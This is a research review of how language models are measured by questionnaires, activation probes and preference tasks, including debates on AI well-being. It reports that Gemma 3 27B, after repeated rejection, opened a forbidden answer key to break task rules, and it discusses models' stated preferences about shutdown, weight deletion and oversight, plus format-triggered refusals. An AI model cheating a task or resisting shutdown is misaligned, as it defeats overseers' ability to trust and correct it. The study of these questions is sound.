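Human questionnaires might fail because extraversion and sexism are the wrong concepts for describing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested this explanation with 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which became the new questionnaire's scales.

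To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from each of the 25 models, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models and the reliability of the human ratings.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
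|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers of help) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The correlations between self-report and human ratings average 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain a figure this low. For guardedness, the ratings have a reliability of 0.62, which would allow a correlation of up to √0.62 = 0.79. Human and model raters broadly agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-reports didn't match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations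 above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ceiling is √0.31 = 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that, though the interval for this scale still includes zero. Self-described verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with word count, compared with 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers of help, perhaps because the scale is more about extras than length.

The behavioural task could still partly explain the result. Twenty requests may not give a model enough chances to be bold or guarded, and Contreras wrote them for an earlier set of scales before matching them to the final five. But the agreement between human and model raters shows that the replies revealed stable differences, so this is a better test of ecological validity than the reference letters.

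Another result suggests that the questionnaire format affects the scores. Some items described a short scenario and offered four possible actions instead of a scale of agreement. The models' scores on these items were unrelated to their scores on the agreement items, with an average correlation of −0.07, even when both concerned the same tendency. The self-reports were therefore inconsistent with each other as well as with behaviour.

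Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. This gap is a reason not to use language models for all the rating. The judges' ratings and the models' self-reports may both reflect the same standard for how a good assistant sounds, which would be another form of method variance. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is one of several comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

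### Personality scores and risky choices

While these studies compare different models, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked within each model in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire, a self-control questionnaire and several tasks from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. Another tested for sycophancy by having the model judge a moral dilemma and then face a user who disagreed. The other tasks measured stereotyped word associations and whether the model's stated confidence was accurate and consistent.

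The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and random seed, then tested whether runs with a higher score on a trait also showed more of the behaviour that the trait predicts in people. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, but only 52% of those went in the direction seen in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

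This is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears, because the small variations between runs needn't match even if both averages accurately describe the model. The same is true when two questionnaires are given repeatedly to one model.

A second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. The researchers instructed the models to be agreeable and tested whether their scores predicted which runs had the instruction. With one wording of the instruction, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the run had it by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03, and by at most about 1.4 with the other wordings.

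The instruction therefore changed how the models described themselves far more than how they handled disagreement. Instructing them to show more self-control also had no reliable effect on their gambling. The sycophancy result alone might not show a mismatch, because an agreeable character doesn't have to abandon its moral judgements whenever a user objects, but that explanation doesn't apply to the gambling result.

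### Specific questions in the same conversation

Even in people, broad personality traits predict single behaviours poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the previous study's team, therefore tried more specific questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. An item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. They tested 11 models on four tasks, giving the questionnaire either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

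| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour on the first three tasks at 0.40 on average, about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07, so the objection that earlier studies used the wrong questionnaire is partly right.

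But when a model answers the questionnaire and then does the task in the same conversation, its answers are part of the input for the task. When the two were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relationship between answers and behaviour over all the tasks. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The sycophancy results suggest why. The models' stated intentions correlated at 0.59 between the two arrangements, but their behaviour correlated at only −0.02. Answering the questionnaire seems to have changed how the models behaved afterwards, which made it look like a good predictor. This matters in practice because a model advising a user has not usually just answered a questionnaire about its intentions.

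The models that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased in a given run produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with psychological theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That reading is generous, since stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation in people.

### Reading a model's activations

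If a questionnaire can change behaviour, it may also change whatever it is supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, looked for this inside eight open models. As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property of the model's state from these numbers:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

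The h values are activations and the w values are weights. To build a probe for well-being, the researchers collect activations from contrasting responses, such as cheerful and miserable ones, and find weights that separate the two groups. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but with only two, 2.0 and 0.5, and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3.

A probe's weights also define a direction in which researchers can push the model's activations, which is called steering. If pushing them in the "well-being" direction makes the model write more cheerfully, the probe has found something that affects the output. Most of the probes passed this kind of check, but the impulsivity probe failed it in two of the eight models.

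Martorell and Bianchi made probes for well-being, interest, focus and impulsivity, then had models hold ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 and compared its rating with the probe's score before and after the question.

Asking the question moved the probe score by about 3.1 standard deviations. In the two-number example, if scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.7, a shift this large would take the score from 1.3 to about 3.5. The ratings were only weakly related to the score before the question and much more strongly related to the score after it.

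Even if the questions raised the score by a large amount, the ratings could still show at which turns it had been higher, as long as the increase was the same each time. The weak relationship with the score before the question is a more serious problem, because researchers want to know about the model's state at that point. The stronger relationship afterwards is also less impressive than it looks, since the model is about to write its rating and the probe may partly be detecting that number.

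The ratings weren't specific to their own states either. Across eight models and four states, the rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only nine of 32 combinations. Picking one of the four probes at random would be right eight times on average. The ratings of the four states were also correlated with each other (0.23 on average), although the probe scores were not. This resembles response bias in ordinary questionnaires.

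The models' ratings of their own states were related to their ratings of the user's states (coefficients of 0.27 to 0.38) nearly as strongly as to their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, the relationship with the user's rating was stronger. The models may therefore have been rating the mood of the whole conversation.

Steering did change the ratings in the expected direction, so they depend on internal signals to some extent. Martorell and Bianchi treat this as evidence that models can use information about their own states, but not that the ratings are a trustworthy measure of those states. That seems right, though their probe may detect the emotional tone of the text rather than a state of the model, and they tried only one wording of each question. Even if the probe detects only tone, a rating that doesn't follow the tone of the model's last reply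 is a poor measure of the model's state.

### What models can report about themselves

Other experiments have found closer agreement between what models say about themselves and what they do. Researchers trained models to behave in a particular way, or to give certain factors more weight in their decisions, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies. The researchers could check the descriptions against the training, whereas a questionnaire about extraversion has no known correct answer.

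In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, so that the correct answer was known, and tested whether the model reported anything unusual. Some models sometimes noticed the addition and correctly named the concept. In yes-or-no versions of this test, the added pattern can make a small model answer "yes" to any question. Researchers can avoid this bias by asking the model which of several sentences they added the pattern to.

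These results show that a model's statements about itself can sometimes be accurate. They don't validate personality or well-being scores, because noticing an artificially strong signal is a different task from judging one's usual level of anxiety. Accuracy also seems to vary with the subject. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, a model's statements about its confidence predicted its behaviour in a separate conversation, but its statements about sycophancy did not.

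A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They had models reason about their own temperature setting and found that the models could appear to introspect without meeting this standard. For instance, a model that notices its last paragraph was incoherent might correctly guess that its temperature is high, but anyone else who read the paragraph might guess the same.

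The source of a model's self-description hardly matters for predicting behaviour. If a model correctly reports that it adds too many disclaimers, the report is useful to a developer even if the model learned this from articles about chatbots. The source matters much more when someone cites a rating as evidence of an inner state. Researchers can test whether a model has special access to its own state by giving a second model the same conversation and asking it to predict the first model's state. If the second model's predictions are as accurate as the first model's self-report, the self-report gives no evidence of special access.

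## Asking about preferences and well-being in different ways

Researchers have no independent way to check how much a model minds being shut down, or whether it has a sense of purpose. They therefore have to ask about preferences and well-being in several ways and see whether the results agree.

Tagliabue and Dung asked about preferences and well-being in different ways in two experiments, reported in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025, updated May 2026). They assume that a language model might have well-being, but don't argue that it does. They also assume that a model with well-being would usually be better off when it got what it preferred.

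### Stated interests and four rooms of letters

The first experiment compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they chose. Tagliabue and Dung asked each model what it would like to talk about in three different wordings and collected 100 replies to each wording. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

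They then wrote 20 letters on each model's favourite topics and put them in a virtual environment with three other sets of 20, each in its own room. In one condition, the model explored freely. In the others, it paid coins to enter a room or earned coins for entering.

| Letters in the room | Price of entry | Reward for entry |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated interests | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
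| Repetitive tasks | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism and belittling remarks | 2 coins | 20 coins |

Each session began with a tour of the rooms, so the model had seen previews of all the letters before choosing. The table below shows the average share of letters from the favourite-topic room, over ten sessions per condition. A model with no preference would average about 25%.

| Model | Free exploration | Paying to enter | Earning by entering |
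|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

During free exploration, Sonnet 4 exceeded 25% in all ten sessions and Opus 4 in nine, so these two models' choices agreed well with what they said they preferred. Sonnet 3.7 also named favourite topics, but it didn't favour the letters about them.

The agreement may have little to do with the topics, because the other rooms offered chores or insults. A model that prefers open-ended discussion to making lists would choose the first room even if it had never mentioned consciousness. Offering each model the letters written for another model would test whether its own stated interests mattered.

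Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have reduced visits to the most expensive room almost to zero, so even a 25% share of visits suggests a strong preference. But the price was a poor test of how strong the preference was, because the coins had no stated use and the models rarely ran short of them. Opus 4 started with 200 coins and had at least 128 left in every session with a recorded balance. One payment also let the model read any number of letters in the room.

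Rewards had a larger effect. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 on its favourite topics, and Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Opus 4 still read slightly more on its favourite topics (3.6 against 3.3), which Tagliabue and Dung count as a preference that persisted despite the reward. The individual sessions don't support this, since Opus 4 read more critical letters in five, more favourite-topic letters in four, and equal numbers in one.

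The models could also earn coins by walking in and out without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 did this so often that it collected an average of 1,150 coins per session. Its visits to the critical room are therefore weak evidence of whether it preferred the letters there.

### A well-being scale with an extra task

The second experiment used the Ryff scale, a questionnaire on psychological well-being. It has 42 statements, seven for each of six subscales: autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). After reverse-scoring, the total runs from 42 to 294, and higher totals mean greater well-being.

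Tagliabue and Dung first adapted some items to suit a model. For example, they changed a statement about enjoying conversations with family and friends to "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others". Many of the models they tried refused to answer 80–100% of the time, so the sample includes only models that would describe themselves: the three Claude models and Hermes 3 70B, an open model built on Llama 3.1.

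Each item appeared in a new conversation, either alone or with one of five additions:

- an instruction to put the reply in a code block
- an instruction to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol
- an instruction to add a flower emoji after every word
- a dialogue between two people about their self-doubt, which the model had to rate for publication in a newspaper
- an instruction to assume a dislike of cats.

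The wording of the items stayed the same, so the experiment tests the effect of surrounding text rather than wording sensitivity, although the paper's abstract refers to "semantically equivalent prompts". Some of the added text also gave the model a reason to answer differently. A dialogue about self-doubt is relevant to self-acceptance, and the cat instruction requires the model to take on a new trait.

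The table shows the average total for each model, from 20 runs per condition at temperature 0.7, less a few unusable ones.

| Addition | Hermes 3 70B | Opus 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160.7 | 177.7 | 210.0 | 170.3 |
| Code block | 165.2 | 204.0 | 212.6 | 190.6 |
| Mathematical symbols | 173.4 | 194.1 | 194.4 | 172.2 |
| Flower emoji | 182.9 | 199.1 | too many refusals | 175.0 |
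| Dialogue | 167.3 | 198.7 | 253.1 | 202.2 |
| Dislike of cats | 154.7 | 195.5 | 235.7 | 198.0 |

The code block raised Opus 4's total by 26.4 points, about a tenth of the possible range. Tagliabue and Dung also give the effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within each group:

d = (204.0 − 177.7)/4.6 = 5.7

The d of 5.7 is the change divided by the standard deviation across reruns of one prompt. Reruns differ much less than people do, so the 0.8 that psychologists usually call a large effect isn't a useful benchmark here. The d of 5.7 shows that the change wasn't sampling noise, and the average change is 0.6 points per item on a seven-point scale.

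Sonnet 3.7's total changed the most, rising by 43 points after the dialogue, or about one point per item. This prompt asked for two ratings, one of the dialogue and one of the statement. The scoring script discarded replies with two different numbers, so it may sometimes have scored the dialogue rating as an answer to the scale. But a rating that stayed the same for every statement would have pulled the total towards the middle of the range, so this error can't explain the rise.

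These changes affect comparisons between models too. Opus 4 scores higher than Sonnet 4 when the items appear alone, but lower after the dialogue or the cat instruction. The study tested only one version of each addition, so the results can't show whether other code-block instructions would also raise Opus 4's score.

The flower instruction made Sonnet 3.7 decline so many items that its results were unusable. It usually replied that an AI shouldn't answer, although it had answered the same statements in every other condition. A change of format can therefore trigger refusals even when the question stays the same.

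### Several profiles or fewer neutral answers?

Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scale doesn't measure one stable state of well-being, and the table supports them. They also suggest that some models have several coherent ways of describing themselves, like a radio on which a slight turn of the dial brings in another station just as clearly.

The paper's evidence for coherence is that answers within each subscale were similar after reverse-scoring. A completed form passed if the standard deviation of its answers was below 2 in at least four of the six subscales. Nearly all forms passed, except those Hermes completed with the flower instruction, of which only 67% passed.

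The rule excludes random answering because twenty forms filled in at random would be very unlikely to all pass. Numbers picked at random from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of exactly 2, so a single random form would pass between one third and two thirds of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation.

The rule doesn't exclude a model that ignores the statements and always gives the same middling answer. This follows from the scoring key of the original scale, published as SPARQTools' *Psychological Wellbeing (42 items)* (2022), which reverses exactly half of the items. If a model answers c every time, 21 items score c and the other 21 score 8 − c:

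total = 21c + 21(8 − c) = 168

The constant c cancels, so any constant answer gives a total of 168. Three of the four models had totals within ten points of this when the items appeared alone. The reversed items are spread evenly, three or four in each subscale, which gives the following standard deviations. The two values in each row come from dividing by seven or by six when calculating the variance.

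| Answer to every item | Total | Standard deviation in each subscale | Passes the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 or 5 | 168 | 0.99 or 1.07 | Yes |
| 2 or 6 | 168 | 1.98 or 2.14 | Depends on the formula |
| 1 or 7 | 168 | 2.97 or 3.21 | No |

This calculation from the rule doesn't show that any model answered this way, and it assumes that the adapted scale kept the original key. But many neutral answers would be unsurprising, since option 4 means "neither agree nor disagree" and Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may favour the middle.

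In the conditions with higher totals, such as 204.0 for Opus 4 and 253.1 for Sonnet 3.7, the models must have agreed more with favourable statements than with unfavourable ones. Constant answers or a general shift towards agreement can't explain these totals, because the balanced keying cancels both.

The added tasks may have made some models choose the neutral answer less often, which is a simpler explanation than the radio. Suppose Opus 4 answers each of the 42 items with either a 4, which is neutral, or an answer one point more favourable. Its total is 178 with 10 favourable answers and 204 with 36. It would have the same opinion of itself in both conditions but would express it more often in the second.

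If the bare prompt happens to produce unusually neutral answers, that would also explain why all five additions raised Opus 4's total, since each is compared with that same baseline. Tagliabue and Dung treat the shared direction as a kind of consistency. The baseline explanation fits Hermes less well, because its average moved from below the neutral total of 168 to well above it.

Tagliabue and Dung saved the answer to every item, so anyone could test these explanations. They could first count the 4s in each condition, then average each item over the 20 runs and correlate the 42 averages between conditions. If the same items remain the most favourable and the answers only move further from 4, the model has one profile whose strength varies between conditions. If the order of the items changes between conditions but repeats within each, the radio comparison is apt.

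### Five ways to ask about the same outcomes

Studies of what models prefer often contradict one another, and it is hard to tell why because they tend to use different models, outcomes and questions. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method of asking. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and losing memory between conversations. Eight models evaluated all of them by five methods, five times each.

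| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two outcomes |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it will pick |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until the outcome that comes with them becomes too intense, with intensity given as a number |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same, with intensity described in words |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another |

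Hung averaged the scores over the models and correlated the methods across the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Someone who used only forced choice and self-prediction would conclude that the preferences were extremely robust, even though the questions in those two methods were nearly the same.

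The negative correlation may come from a mistake. Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal ramp and acknowledges that its scores could be reversed. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the correlation of 0.01, which involves the other ramp.

Hung then measured how consistently the models differed from one another across methods. Of the variance specific to individual models, 87.6% changed with the method. Some of this would appear even if every method measured the same underlying preferences, because each score comes from limited data. When Hung simulated 200 studies under that condition, the share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%, so noise alone can't account for the result.

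The same analysis gives the reliability of 0.348 for five methods, and 0.051 for a single answer by a single method. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the five-method reliability only to 0.378, while doubling the number of methods raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods, or more if many of them were as similar as forced choice and self-prediction.

These low figures are easy to misread, because they describe how reliably the methods *distinguish* models. The models in the main analysis mostly agreed about the outcomes, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between their rankings, and Hung's formula gives no credit for preferences that all models share. To describe one model's ranking without comparing it with others, the shared part should count as real preference too. Hung's variances are 0.188 for the shared ranking, 0.028 for each model's departures from it,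 0.312 and 0.196 for the ways these change with the method, and 0.328 for differences between repeats. The reliability is then

(0.188 + 0.028)/(0.188 + 0.028 + (0.312 + 0.196)/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.65.

The same calculation gives 0.21 for one method and one answer. One method is therefore a poor measure of even a single model's ranking, but five methods together are considerably better than one would expect from 0.348.

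Reliability also varied between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so the methods agreed about which models were more willing to accept it. It was zero for deleting a model's weights (its parameters), reducing its computing power, losing its memory and leaving a distressing conversation. As Hung notes, the models weren't necessarily indifferent to those outcomes. They may all have had equally strong preferences about them, or the methods may have failed to detect differences between the models.

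The main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the other three had gaps in their data. One of these, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 18% of the questions, and every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Its omission is awkward because its developer, Anthropic, has promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Hung also planned to include a behavioural task and the Ryff scale but ran neither, so the study doesn't show whether the results of any of the five methods match the models' behaviour.

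### Votes and dollar amounts

Economists have long worked on a similar problem with people. Cleaner rivers aren't sold in a market, so economists ask people how they would vote on a policy that cleans a river and raises their taxes. With no market price to compare the answers to, they check whether the answers make sense. For example, they check whether fewer people vote yes when the tax is higher, and whether people value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it includes.

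Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these checks to six language models, using a published survey on water quality. Each model advised a household with a stated income and voted yes or no on nine policies, at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000 for five years. The advisory role makes the checks stricter. A person who would pay less for a policy that does everything another does and more may simply have unusual tastes, but advising a household to do so is a mistake.

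At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 answers in the first round, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, yes votes fell to 0% and 8% respectively at $3,000. Both models also passed every check the data allowed on the size of the improvement and the household's income.

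In an earlier, open-ended round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 across the nine policies, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. These figures are hard to reconcile with voting yes at $3,000. The household in that round also had a higher income, $100,000, which should have made the amounts higher than the votes implied.

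A bias towards "yes" might explain the difference, since it can affect a vote but not a dollar amount. The usual formula for the probability of a yes vote at tax t shows when this matters:

log-odds of yes = α − βt

Here α is the support for the policy when the tax is zero, and β is how quickly support falls as the tax rises. The tax at which the vote splits evenly, α/β, estimates what the policy is worth. If a model has a bias b towards "yes", the estimate rises by b/β.

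| | α | β | Estimate without bias | Estimate with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price matters a lot | 3.0 | 0.002 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Price matters a little | 0.3 | 0.0002 | $1,500 | $6,500 |

In these invented examples, the same bias adds $500 in one case and $5,000 in the other. With a moderate bias, a model that responds weakly to price could therefore vote yes at every tax in the survey. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so they couldn't separate a preference for the last option from support for the policy. They plan to swap the order.

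The amounts were unstable too. Letting the models reason before giving a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. So the disagreement between votes and amounts doesn't show that the amounts were right.

The open-ended round didn't include the newest models, so it is also unclear whether their votes and amounts would match. Their votes implied values about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass all the checks by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income. Coherent answers therefore don't show that the rule behind them is a good one.

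### From agreement to a common cause

Tagliabue and Dung argue that any single measure of well-being may be invalid, but that if several independent measures correlate across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they measure the same thing. Scientists reason similarly when they infer pain in an animal that limps, guards a wound and stops doing both after a painkiller.

It is essential that the measures are independent. Suppose that each of three measures of distress rises with probability 0.9 if a model is in a distress-like state, and with probability 0.5 if it isn't. If their errors are independent, all three rise with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 if the model is in that state and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it isn't. That makes this result 5.8 times as likely if the state exists, so someone who gave the state a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 39%.

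Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a gloomy conversation raises all three measures together without any such state. The ratio falls to 0.73/0.5 ≈ 1.5, and the 10% rises only to 14%. The three measures together provide less evidence than a single measure unaffected by gloomy conversations, which would raise the 10% to 17%.

Shared causes of this kind are common in language models. Response bias can raise two questionnaire scores together, and the mood of a conversation can affect both a model's self-ratings and the readings from probes of its activations. Tagliabue and Dung say that their measures are more likely to miss real well-being than to detect it falsely. This claim is doubtful unless researchers have ruled out such causes, since each can make measures agree even when there is no well-being.

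Deliberately changing one measure to see whether others change too is a better test than observing that they vary together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes texts and images optimised so that models choose them over alternatives. These inputs also made the models rate themselves more highly and write more cheerfully, although the optimisation had used only the choices. The researchers see this as evidence that the measures share an underlying construct.

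The result shows that the measures share some cause, but that cause may just be the cheerful tone of the input. One optimised text describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread. A passage like this would probably make the text that follows more cheerful, including the model's description of itself. In contrived tests, models chose such a text over saving a human life, which suggests that the optimisation partly exploited a weakness in the choice task. A better test would use an input that models strongly prefer but that has a neutral or sad tone.

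In *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental objection. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. Doctors validate measures of depression and chronic pain by comparing several indicators, but the human body stays fixed while they do so. A language model's answers, choices and activations all depend on parameters that its developer can adjust, so agreement among them may reflect training rather than a hidden state. A faulty safety test also eventually leads to visible harm, whereas nothing in the outside world would expose an error in a measure of well-being.

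Agreement between the measures is informative even if, as this objection holds, training shaped both what a model says and what it does. Education and upbringing also shape a person's words and actions together, and the resulting disposition is real. If training makes a model report frustration, choose to stop and cut corners in unfamiliar tasks, it has created a tendency that is useful to know about. The objection is much stronger against calling that tendency well-being, because agreement is evidence that something connects the measures but doesn't identify what.

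In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reply to Xiao and colleagues by dropping that further step. They use "functional welfare" for dispositions that resemble the effects of doing well or badly and that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing. A model can have these dispositions whether or not it feels anything. Observations could then show that their claim is wrong, for instance if the measures don't move together or don't predict behaviour in new situations.

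They tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by repeatedly telling it that its answers were wrong. They also tested it in conversations with an evasive user or a user in crisis, each with a matched control. The measures included another model's rating of Gemma's frustration, a questionnaire on negative emotions, and probes of its activations.

All the measures moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations. Rated frustration rose most, by 4.25 points out of 10, when a user rejected replies to ordinary requests. Self-reported negative emotion peaked with the evasive user, and a probe for desperation peaked with the user in crisis. After a neutral final message, rated frustration fell almost to zero, while the questionnaire score stayed high. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that they had found several related states rather than one.

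The behavioural results were also mixed. After seven rejections, Gemma broke rules in 65% of opportunities, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. The probes for frustration and desperation predicted the rule-breaking, but the rated frustration of Gemma's replies did not. Rejection didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors, and pushing its activations in the "desperation" direction didn't increase rule-breaking.

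A model can also infer from rejection that its current approach isn't working, which gives it a reason to try another one, including looking up the answer. To separate this from frustration, researchers could report the same failures in a friendly tone and in a hostile one. If the model opened the answer key equally often with both tones but reported more distress with the hostile one, its distress score would not explain the rule-breaking.

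## How the problem changes with model size

Many of the worst results so far came from small models. Reversing the answer options on the sexism test, for example, changed most of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but few of the 14B version's. There is some evidence that the problem fades as models grow, but a large model usually differs from a small one in much more than its number of parameters.

### What else differs between small and large models

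A 7B model from 2023 and a leading model from 2026 differ in training data and amount of post-training as well as size. The best comparisons use several sizes of one family, such as the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because developers sometimes train the smaller models in a family on the outputs of a larger one.

Model size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. These differ in mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3 235B, which has 235B parameters but uses only 22B for each token. Serapio-García and colleagues count active parameters, while other studies count the total.

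Their study of two Big Five questionnaires separates the effects of size and post-training better than most, because it includes base and post-trained versions of the same models. The table gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires on the same trait, and the last column gives the difference between that correlation and the correlations for different traits. These figures come from the paper's summary table, so those for Llama 2 70B differ slightly from the ones given earlier.

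| Model | Same trait, base | Same trait, post-trained | Gap, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| PaLM 8B | not tested | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| PaLM 540B | not tested | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The base versions of Llama 2 did not improve with a tenfold increase in size. In the post-trained versions, the gap widened with size, though the gains seem to level off. It grew by 0.18 from PaLM 8B to 62B and by 0.10 from 62B to 540B. Another post-trained version of PaLM, also 62B but trained on more text, reached 0.48.

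Because the models were playing characters, the gains with size may only mean that larger models follow a character description more consistently. Some checks didn't improve with size. For example, conscientiousness scores were more strongly related to valuing achievement in Llama 2-Chat 7B than in the 13B and 70B versions.

Post-training can also change which edits affect a model. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that models trained on human preferences reacted less than other models to rewordings that are known to bias people, but more to changes such as typing errors. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured how well simulated people kept their values across conversations, and found that the Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. Phi models are small, so if they are used as the small models in a size comparison, a difference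 between families could look like an effect of size.

### 250 question orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran PERSIST, an unusually large test of how model size matters. The final version, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, lists 29 models of up to 671B parameters, though its abstract gives 25 models and a maximum of 685B. The tests that divide models by size cover 23 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

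The models answered 71 items on a five-point scale, 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They answered the items one after another in a single conversation, at temperature zero. Tosato and colleagues repeated this with the items in 250 random orders, calculated the standard deviation of each model's answers to each item, and averaged these over the items.

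Larger models varied less (p < 0.001), but the average standard deviation was still above 0.3 points in models with more than 400B parameters. That average comes from one or two models, Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps DeepSeek V3. The 2025 preprint reported an average above 0.4.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is less dramatic than it may sound. A model that answers 4 in 90% of orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of

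√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

Tosato and colleagues contrast models' instability with the relatively stable way people see themselves, but they didn't test people with the questions in different orders. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people gave the same answer to duplicate personality items only about 73% of the time. If every changed answer moved by one point, the standard deviation within a person would be √(0.27/2) ≈ 0.37. The largest models may therefore be about as steady as people on single items.

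Trait scores could be even steadier than individual item scores. The Big Five Inventory has about nine items per trait, so a change of 0.3 points per item becomes a change of about 0.1 points in the trait average if the items change independently, but stays at 0.3 if they all move together.

This variation is also avoidable if each item is given in a new conversation. At temperature zero, apart from small rounding effects, item order can change an answer only through the earlier exchanges in the conversation.

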